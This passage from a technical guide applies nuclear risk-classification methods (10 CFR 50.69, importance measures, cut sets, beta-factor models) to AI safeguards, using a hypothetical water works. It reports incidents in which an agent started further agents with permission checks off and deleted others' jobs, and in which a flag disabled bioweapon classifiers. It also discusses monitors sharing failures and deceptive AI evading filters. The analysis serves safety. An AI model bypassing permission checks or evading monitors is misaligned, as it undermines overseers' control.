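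### The four boxes of 10 CFR 50.69

US nuclear regulators labeled equipment "safety-related" if a plant needed it in a fixed set of accidents, which they chose before there was much operating experience. Plants later built probabilistic risk assessments, which combine event trees and fault trees for the whole reactor. According to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, these assessments showed that the label covered some equipment that matters little to safety and left out some that matters a great deal.

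The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 2004 with an optional rule, 10 CFR 50.69, which keeps the old label and adds a separate judgement of whether the component performs a "safety significant function". The rule's text in the eCFR, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could seriously affect risk, safety margins or defence in depth (several layers of protection). Together, the label and the judgement sort components into four categories, RISC-1 to RISC-4.

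The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, tried the idea first, under an exemption that the NRC granted in 2001. By March 2004 it had sorted 66,058 components, as South Texas Project's *Status Review of the Exemption from Certain Special Treatment Requirements* (2004) records:

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: 3,971 | RISC-2: 456 |
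| **Low significance** | RISC-3: 13,755 | RISC-4: 47,876 |

Of the 17,726 components with the safety-related label, 78% proved to be of low significance. Fewer than 1% of the components without the label were significant, but these 456 are more worrying because the old label had left them out.

The proportion of safety-related components that have low significance varies widely between systems. *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries* (Helander, 2024) gives results for three systems at another American plant. The proportion was 46% in the system that removes residual heat from the reactor and 54% in the main steam system. In the ventilation system, all but six of the 1,404 safety-related components had low significance. Almost 10% of the main steam components that were not classified as safety-related were significant.

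At the works, the dose filter and the limiter belong in RISC-1 because people regard both as safeguards and both matter. The monitor, which is sold as a dashboard, and the log belong in RISC-2. The filter that blocks instructions for making weapons belongs in RISC-3, and the invoice program belongs in RISC-4.

The rule still requires "reasonable confidence" that RISC-3 equipment can do its job in an accident, as well as periodic inspection and testing, but a plant can test it less often and buy ordinary commercial parts. South Texas reported no increase in failures after it extended test intervals. This is weak evidence, because the plant had begun to use the exemption only in 2002 and long outages then delayed the work.

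The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, had already noted in *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001) that no model predicts how special treatment affects a component's failure rate. South Texas instead assumed that every exempted component would fail ten times as often, and found that the increase in risk was acceptably small. It supported the factor of ten with failure data, but those data came only from normal operation.

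The committee also reports that the plant used numerical measures to rank only about 6% of the components in its safety systems, and that a panel of experts judged the other 94%. The panel's method treated the instruments and controls that operators might need in an emergency as significant, so a monitor wasn't graded lower just because it only informed someone.

Finland uses risk assessments more cautiously. Helander explains that a high calculated importance can raise a component's safety class there, but in practice a low one generally doesn't reduce it. American operators have found the option to reduce requirements attractive. By September 2025, they had applied to use the rule at 73 reactor units, and the NRC had approved 67 of the applications, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Risk assessment plays an even larger role in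 Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that the NRC approved in March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes risk assessment as central to safety classification under those rules.

### Two importance measures

NEI's method uses two importance measures. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that would disappear if the component were perfect. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component has failed, divided by the present risk:

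Fussell-Vesely = (R − R₀) / R

Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

Here R is the present risk, R₀ is the risk with a perfect component, and R₁ is the risk with a failed one. At the works, R is the yearly rate of harm from both chains:

R = (10 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.1) × 0.118 ≈ 0.0124

The 0.05 is the filter's chance of missing an overdose command. Replacing it with 1 gives R₁ = 0.0236, so the filter's risk achievement worth is 1.9. Replacing it with 0 gives R₀ = 0.0118, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.05. If the log fails, detection always fails, and the 0.118 becomes 1. If the log is perfect, only the 10% of misses by the monitor and operator remain. The other components follow in the same way:

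| Component | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| Monitor with operator | 8.5 | 0.83 |
| Pump limiter | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Dose filter | 1.9 | 0.05 |

The log ranks above the filter on both measures, although everyone at the works would call the filter a safeguard and hardly anyone would call the log one. Losing the filter would not quite double the risk, because the limiter would still stop 99% of the overdose commands and the filter does not affect the drift.

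The log and the monitor have the same risk achievement worth because detection fails completely if either one fails. Their Fussell-Vesely values differ because the log is already fairly reliable, while the monitor and operator miss one wrong dose in ten. The team should therefore focus on maintaining the log's current reliability and improving the monitor and the operator's response. Halving the misses by the monitor and operator would remove about 42% of the expected harm, while a perfect filter would remove only 5%.

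(The Fussell-Vesely values add up to more than 1 because some of the shares overlap. A perfect filter and a perfect limiter would each eliminate the whole of Chain A.)

NEI treats a component as a candidate for safety significance if it exceeds any one of three thresholds:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, summed over all the ways the component can fail
- a risk achievement worth above 2 for any single way it can fail
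- a risk achievement worth above 20 for a common-cause failure that includes it

In NEI's worked example, a valve's highest individual risk achievement worth is 1.7, which is below the threshold. None of its failure modes has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but together they add up to 0.011. The valve also belongs to a group of three whose shared failure has a risk achievement worth of 54. An engineer who considered only the valve's individual failure modes would have misclassified it.

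All four components at the works, including the filter, exceed the Fussell-Vesely threshold of half a percent of the risk. NEI chose its thresholds from values already accepted in similar nuclear applications. Half a percent is a large share for one of a reactor's thousands of components, but almost any component would exceed it when the calculation includes only four safeguards. The ranking is therefore more useful to the works than the thresholds.

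In NEI's process, engineers run further checks before giving a low grade to a component that falls below every threshold. They recalculate its importance with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, and with no equipment out for maintenance. They also check its contribution to defence in depth, and an expert panel reviews the result. The panel can always raise a grade but can lower one only in limited cases.

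### One assumption that reorders the ranking

The ranking depends heavily on the guess that the slow drift begins once in ten years. If it begins once in 200 years instead, the filter's risk achievement worth rises from 1.9 to 10.5 and the limiter's from 5.7 to 50.5, while the log and the monitor stay at 8.5. The Fussell-Vesely importance of the filter and the limiter rises to 0.5, compared with 0.15 for the log. The filter then outranks the log on both measures, although neither component has changed.

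Operating experience would take a long time to show how often drifts begin. The works has a 67% chance of having no drifts in its first four years if they begin once in ten years on average, and a 98% chance if they begin once in 200 years. Four years without a drift are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate.

NEI recognises a similar problem in reactors, where a pessimistic estimate of flooding can dominate the total and make everything else look unimportant. Its remedy is to calculate the measures twice, with and without the dominant contributor. At the works, the filter has a risk achievement worth of 20 and the limiter 100 when the drift is left out, so anyone who saw both sets of results would be reluctant to neglect the filter.

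South Texas found that most changes in its components' categories came from revisions to the risk model, and none from components performing worse. The plant therefore gave extra attention to components just below the thresholds, including any with a risk achievement worth between 1.8 and 2. The dose filter, at 1.9, would fall in that range.

A calculation also can't rank components that were left out of it. The program that supervises the dose filter has no importance value because neither chain includes it. South Texas had a similar problem with its instrument cabinets, and withdrew their categories because the cabinets contained parts without their own identification tags. Someone still has to judge any component without an importance value, as the South Texas panel did for most of the plant.

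The measures are also ratios, so they don't show whether the total risk is acceptable. If every rate of wrong doses at the works were ten times higher, harm would occur about once in eight years, but every number in the table would stay the same. The works therefore needs an absolute target, such as one harmful event in 1,000 years, before it can decide how good each component must be.

When choosing between the filter and the log, the team can calculate the measures for both drift rates and grade each component by its higher result, instead of settling on one estimate. The filter then keeps its fifty hours of testing, and the log, which the inventory lists as a record, also gets fifty.

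## Finding single points of failure and common causes

Importance measures vary the reliability of one component at a time and hold the others fixed. At the water works, the team could test the filter and the log for fifty hours each and still miss a setting that turns both off. To find such a weakness, an analyst has to look at combinations of failures and ask what the failures in each combination have in common.

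### Cut sets with one member

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that causes a fault tree's top event and includes only events needed to cause it. For example, a set that contains an unavailable log doesn't also include a sleeping operator, because without the log there would be no alert.

An analyst can find the minimal cut sets with some algebra, writing an OR gate as addition and an AND gate as multiplication. For the works, let A be an overdose command, F a filter miss, L a limiter failure, D a slow drift, G an unavailable log and M a miss by the monitor or the operator. The top event is

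T = AFL(G + M) + D(G + M)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the four sets found earlier for the two chains:

T = AFLG + AFLM + DG + DM

In larger trees, one product often contains another. The analyst then deletes the longer one, using the rule X + XY = X, because if X is enough to cause the harm, it makes no difference whether Y happens too.

An overdose command and a drift are demands on the safeguards, so the analyst leaves them out when counting failures. Three safeguards have to fail before an overdose reaches a customer, but only one has to fail during a drift. The log, the monitor and the operator are therefore each a single point of failure in Chain B, and a more detailed tree would add the chlorine sensor and the valve.

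A short cut set deserves close attention, but it isn't always likely to occur. Two filters that each miss half of all overdose commands would together miss one in four, whereas a single good valve might fail once in 10,000 demands.

A more serious limitation is that a cut set contains only events that someone included in the fault tree. If two filters run on the same computer but the tree shows their failures only as separate events, the resulting cut set will seem to need two failures, even though a failure of the computer could disable both filters.

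### The nuclear single-failure criterion

American reactor designers follow a rule based on the same idea. The general design criteria in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 require the main safety systems, such as emergency core cooling, to work even if a single component fails. Designers assume that one pump fails, check that the system still works, then repeat this for the next component. Arguing that a failure is unlikely isn't enough. Plants usually meet the requirement by having duplicate pumps, sensors and power supplies.

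The works would pass this test for overdoses, because losing any one of the filter, the limiter and the monitor leaves the other two. It would fail for drifts unless it added protections, such as a second low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor and a program that automatically switches the works to a fixed dose.

A system can meet the single-failure criterion and still be vulnerable to a shared cause. The American definition counts several failures from a single occurrence as one failure, so a burst pipe that floods two pumps would count once. But IEEE 379, the engineering standard for applying the criterion, excludes shared failures caused by design deficiencies or by errors in manufacturing, maintenance and operation. It relies on quality assurance, training and procedures to prevent those. For digital protection systems, regulators also look for diversity, which means doing the same job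 in two different ways.

Software fails mostly through faults in its design and configuration, so an author who borrows only the single-failure criterion will miss most of the shared causes that matter for monitors and filters. Hardware can also fail from a shared cause, as when the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled nearly all of the site's emergency diesel generators at once.

### The beta-factor model

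Engineers often put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for reactor safety studies in the 1970s. It divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that strike both components together, and the rest strike each component independently. If each component fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is approximately

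βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose the works adds a second dose filter, and each filter misses 5% of overdose commands. If the filters are independent, both miss the same command 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If a tenth of their failures are shared, the figure is

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.0050 + 0.0020 ≈ 0.70%

The pair now fails nearly three times as often. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each filter's misses but about 70% of the cases that both filters miss.

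A third filter with the same shared cause adds very little:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two filters both miss | Three filters all miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

With β at 10%, no number of filters can bring the joint miss rate below 0.5%. The works would do slightly better to keep two filters and halve β, which would give 0.48%. (The model assumes that a shared cause disables every filter in the group. Engineers have more elaborate models for causes that strike only some of them.)

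Estimating β is harder than using it. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, has a scoring sheet that gives a β between 0.5% and 10%, with lower values for greater separation and diversity. Those values are for random hardware failures. Two copies of the same filter program will both misread the same command, so β for a programming fault is effectively 100%.

Operating experience at the works won't show whether the two filters fail independently, because they would rarely miss the same command in either case. With ten overdose commands a year, independent filters would both miss the same one about once in 40 years, and filters with a β of 10% would do so about once in 14 years. The team would learn more by looking directly for shared causes.

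### What the safeguards around an AI system can share

Eight dependencies are worth checking in any system that has an AI model at its centre:

| Shared item | How the dependency shows itself |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | The agent and its monitor accept the same false explanation, and both behave differently after the supplier updates the model |
| Training data | Models from different suppliers make the same kind of error, such as misreading a unit that was rare in their examples |
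| Prompt | Two reviewing models with the same instructions overlook the same hazard, and one edit changes both verdicts |
| Configuration flag | Refusals, alerts and log entries all drop to zero at the same moment, without an error message |
| Credentials | Several components lose access when one key expires, and anyone who steals the key can reach them all |
| Network path | Components time out together, and late alerts arrive in a burst when the connection returns |
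| Log store | Every program that reads from it has a gap at the same times, or keeps showing the same old reading |
| Operating team | Several components have the same mistake in their settings, or alerts from all of them go unanswered in the same week |

The author can find these dependencies by listing everything each safeguard needs to run, reach a decision and get someone to act on it. Any item on more than one list is a possible common cause of failure. For example, the dose filter and the monitor at the works might share no code but take their settings from the same file, which one engineer edits.

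A shared model, training set or prompt is the hardest shared dependency to notice in operation because every component keeps running and reporting normally. The author has to give two components that share one the same difficult cases and count how many both get wrong. A shared flag, key, network or log store is easier to test. An engineer can disable it in a copy of the system and see which safeguards stop and whether anyone gets a warning.

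Sharing a base model is common. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes two monitors that check Anthropic's internal use of AI after the fact. They run on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Claude models are reviewing the work of other Claude models. The monitors can still be useful, but multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's assumes that their failures are independent, which nobody has shown.

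The same blog describes an incident in which one gap left an agent both unmonitored and unlogged. An Anthropic employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, but neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring didn't cover these either. People found out when one of these agents deleted many other jobs on the cluster.

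Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. Anthropic says blocking controls now in place would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls address the shared cause directly, whereas a more accurate monitor would have made no difference to agents it wasn't monitoring.

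### The gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

From May 2025 to April 2026, one configuration flag disabled two of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a single setting disabled two safeguards on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. It turned off the classifiers that filter out content that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it stopped the system from logging flagged traffic or sending it to reviewers. Anthropic had intended the setting only for internal use. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, so the classifiers had never protected those platforms.

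About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a model misbehave.

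In October 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection: controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that examines conversations in more depth, and a rapid response to any method of evading the safeguards. Each layer would catch misuse that got past the earlier ones. Careful vetting would compensate for weaker filters where a customer needed them.

On the human-feedback platforms, the classifiers were off, so they blocked nothing and sent no flags to reviewers. The vetting that might have compensated was weak. A single setting was enough to disable both blocking and review, but a fault tree that showed them as separate events would have suggested that two separate failures were needed.

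The flag left some protection in place. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and making a biological weapon takes much more than a conversation. But red-teamers are paid to get past a model's refusals, so the classifiers were most useful against the people the vendors might have hired by mistake.

#### The retrospective review

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the raw transcripts, which the flag did not affect. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

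| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

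This is fairly reassuring evidence about what happened, but it depends on how much Claude Sonnet 5 missed. If staff know which red-teaming conversations contained harmful biological requests, they can check by calculating what share of those the search flagged. The result would be much stronger if the search flagged 95% of them than if it flagged half. This check matters because another of Anthropic's retrospective searches, for security tests with internet access, overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

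Someone could also have found the gap much earlier by counting flags. Excluding Anthropic's own teams, the search flagged 440 transcripts in eleven months, about 40 a month. The live classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but red-teamers were deliberately producing the content the classifiers were supposed to catch, so a month with no flags at all should have made someone suspicious.

The works can't rely on this check, because its dose filter refuses only about ten commands a year. Even a working filter has a 45% chance of refusing nothing in a given month. Staff would have to send it a test command, say 10 milligrams per litre with the pump disconnected, and confirm that the refusal appears in the log.

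#### The corrected rating

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Among the safeguards it cited were real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were in effect exempt, but the vendors were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic now says the February report did not consider the human-feedback platforms.

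Anthropic has since changed its assessment of the February risk to low, which Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives in full as low but not negligible. (Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models in August, but that was because of incidents in security tests.)

The risk rating was raised even though a review found no clear misuse. The review covered only this gap, and Anthropic says that finding it makes other, similar problems more likely. That inference is sensible, because February's evidence included tests of how well the classifiers resisted attack, which can't show whether the classifiers are running on every platform. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right concern, and adds that they often last a long time and affect a great deal of traffic.

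The same platforms already had a second problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The stolen key would have mattered less if the classifiers had been running, so the two weaknesses made each other worse even though they had different causes.

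### The same kind of flag at the water works

Suppose an engineer at the works adds a maintenance flag that switches off the dose filter, the monitor and the log, so that staff can calibrate the pump without needless refusals and alerts. At any given time, there is a 1% chance that someone has left the flag on. The pump limiter has its own wiring, so it keeps working when the flag is on.

While the flag is on, all ten overdose commands a year would reach the limiter, which fails on 1% of them, and nobody would notice a drift. The rate of harm would be 10 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.2 a year. Averaging over the time with the flag on and the time with it off gives

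0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0124 ≈ 0.0143

This is one harmful event in about 70 years instead of 80. The flag's risk achievement worth is 0.2 / 0.0143, or about 14, which is higher than that of any other item:

| Item | Risk achievement worth without the flag | With the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance flag | – | 14.0 |
| Pump limiter | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| Log | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Monitor with operator | 8.5 | 7.4 |
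| Dose filter | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The limiter's value has doubled because it is the only safeguard left while the flag is on. A team that added the flag without repeating the calculation would not know that the limiter now deserves more attention than the log.

The cut sets show the same change. If C stands for the flag going wrong, an analyst replaces F with F + C and G + M with G + M + C. The analyst then multiplies out and deletes any product that contains a shorter one, which gives two new sets, ALC and DC. An overdose can now happen when only two things go wrong, the flag and the limiter, instead of three.

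The obvious remedy is to give each component its own flag, but that turns out to be slightly worse. If each flag has a 1% chance of being on, the yearly rates of harm are:

| Arrangement | Overdoses (Chain A) | Drifts (Chain B) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flag | 0.0006 | 0.0118 | 0.0124 |
| One flag for all three | 0.0016 | 0.0127 | 0.0143 |
| Three separate flags | 0.0008 | 0.0136 | 0.0144 |
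| One flag for the filter, another for the monitor and log | 0.0008 | 0.0127 | 0.0134 |

Separate flags help against overdoses because the filter and the monitor back each other up and are now unlikely to be off together. Detection needs both the monitor and the log, so giving those two separate flags creates two ways for detection to fail instead of one. The best arrangement with flags is therefore one flag for the filter and another shared by the monitor and the log.

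The 1% also depends on how quickly someone notices the flag is on. Suppose staff wrongly leave it on only once in ten years, but it stays on for eleven months, as the gap at Anthropic did. The safeguards are then off about 9% of the time, and the rate of harm rises to 0.030 a year, more than double the original. If a daily check catches the flag, the effect is too small to matter. The check has to run outside the system the flag controls, or the flag may turn it off too.

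The flag's maker intended it as a convenience for maintenance staff, so it fails the intended-purpose test, but it clearly passes the failure-consequence test. The safety case should list it as a separate component, with a limit on how long it may stay on and a named person who must approve its use.

### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

Components can also fail together because they rely on the same assumption about how AI behaves. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such overlaps among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. In their example, ten techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, which is no lower than with a single technique.

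Three of the seven techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. In a variant, another AI gives the ratings. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.

The other four are further from current practice or work differently:

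- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the results.

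Dung and Mai check each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail. One is that developers are unwilling to use it because it costs money or reduces performance. The others are very high or suddenly rising capabilities, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AIs, narrow training that unexpectedly causes broad misbehaviour, tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform, and alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways.

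Their ratings can be read as cut sets. A condition that could defeat every technique in a combination is a set with one member:

| Combination | Conditions that could defeat all of it |
| --- | --- |
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | Five: capability jumps, early deception, broad misbehaviour from narrow training, tasks that are hard to judge, dangerous generalisation |
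| Debate and representation engineering | One: dangerous generalisation |

A developer who used all three techniques in the first row would seem to have three layers of protection but would have little protection against those five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the developer's other techniques. They are especially interested in combining debate with representation engineering, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or that the two are compatible.

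The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some ratings are inconsistent. For example, the summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The analysis leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider a promising extra layer because it differs enough from training methods. Their view is plausible for a monitor that measures chlorine, but less so for one that uses the same base model as the agent.

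One reply to this pessimistic picture is that layers can depend on each other and still reduce risk. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share one without always failing together. Suppose a bad condition is present 20% of the time. Each technique fails with a probability of 40% when it is present and 2.5% when it is not, which averages out at 10%. If the techniques are otherwise independent, two of them fail together with a probability of

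0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² ≈ 3.3%

This is about three times the 1% failure rate for fully independent techniques, but about a third of the rate for one technique alone. Ten such techniques would all fail about once in 50,000 times.

The beta-factor model predicts a much higher joint failure rate for ten layers. With β at 10%, the rate can't fall below 1%, because the model assumes a shared cause defeats every layer. The two models differ in whether the shared condition makes failure certain or only more likely. A configuration flag makes it certain, but a difficult kind of input may only make it more likely, since one filter might catch what another misses. An attacker, or an AI model trying to deceive its overseers, would search for an input that gets past every filter, so the beta-factor model is the safer choice where deliberate evasion is part of the hazard.

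A dependent layer is usually still worth keeping, but it justifies a smaller claim of risk reduction. At the works, a second dose filter with a β of 10% would reduce the share of overdose commands missed from 5% to 0.70%. This would justify claiming a sevenfold reduction for the second filter, rather than the twentyfold reduction that would apply if the two filters were independent.

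## How software safeguards differ from hardware ones

A second dose filter justifies a claim of sevenfold risk reduction only if it shares at most a tenth of its failures with the first. How many failures they share depends largely on what the filters are made of. Two mechanical filters that wear out at different times might come close to that figure, but two copies of the same program would not.

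### Random and systematic failure

A random failure comes from wear or chance physical damage, such as a corroded relay or a broken sensor cable. An engineer with records of thousands of relays can estimate how often they fail, but not which one will fail next. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, training or configuration, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. If the dose filter misreads an unfamiliar unit once, it will misread that unit again, and so will every copy of the filter.

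Suppose the waterworks fits two chlorine sensors, and each is broken 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are broken only 0.01% of the time. But two copies of the dose filter would miss the same 5% of overdose commands as one. The second copy helps only when the first one's computer breaks down, which is usually a random hardware failure.

Regular testing also helps hardware more than software. Suppose the pump limiter fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each failure then lasts six months on average before a test reveals it, so the limiter is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing it every three months would reduce that to 0.25%. Repeating the same test on the filter would achieve little, because a program that passed the first time will pass again.

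Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that a software fault is present from the first day. In that sense a program is either correct or incorrect, and has no failure rate. It still fails at irregular intervals, because the inputs that expose the fault arrive irregularly. The filter's 5% miss rate therefore depends on the agent's commands as much as on the filter. If the agent began to use the unfamiliar unit twice as often, the miss rate would double even though the filter had not changed.

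A language model's chance of missing a given plan comes from its training, which every copy shares, even though the model may flag the plan on one run and pass it on the next. If a model misses a certain kind of plan 90% of the time, three separate runs will all miss it 73% of the time.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. The standby stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle.

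According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), each unit had tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the rocket for which engineers had written the software. The failed conversion raised an exception, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

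Shutting a unit down after an exception is reasonable if the failure is random, because the standby is probably healthy. But here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The board blames a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and suggests that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead.

Engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables that could cause a failed conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

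The faulty code would also have been easy to misclassify. It aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. An analyst who asked what the code was for during flight would have found no function to protect. An analyst who used the failure-consequence test would have reached a different answer, provided they counted an exception as a failure.

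The works could make the same mistake with its dose filter. If the filter stops whenever it receives a malformed command, the standby copy that takes over will receive the same command and stop too. A better filter would reject the command, alert the operator and keep running.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each answer. The promised benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

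In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

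Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct answers on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher can't explain the shared failures.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

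Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study that had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

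Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA study counted identical faults, but coincident failures can defeat a voting system even when the faults differ. They add that a NASA study of 20 programs, written with a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Their reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but it is hard to answer their main point that the critics had not measured how often their own programs failed together.

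Voting reduced failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless. They report in their reply that a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.004%, an improvement of about 17 times. The individual failure rates imply that the improvement would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit of the extra programs by a factor of more than 30.

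### Correlated errors between language models

AI agents can now write the separate versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using programs that five agent systems wrote with 23 models in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
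| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better individually but gained less from voting. Most of their failures came from one mistake about the smallest circle that can enclose three points, and programs from different companies and in different languages made the same mistake. Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, but the others failed on an average of 416 inputs, no better than the average single program.

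Using different models reduces shared failures but doesn't make failures independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which safeguards often exist to handle.

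Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies, so buying the best model from another company may provide less independence than a safety case author expects.

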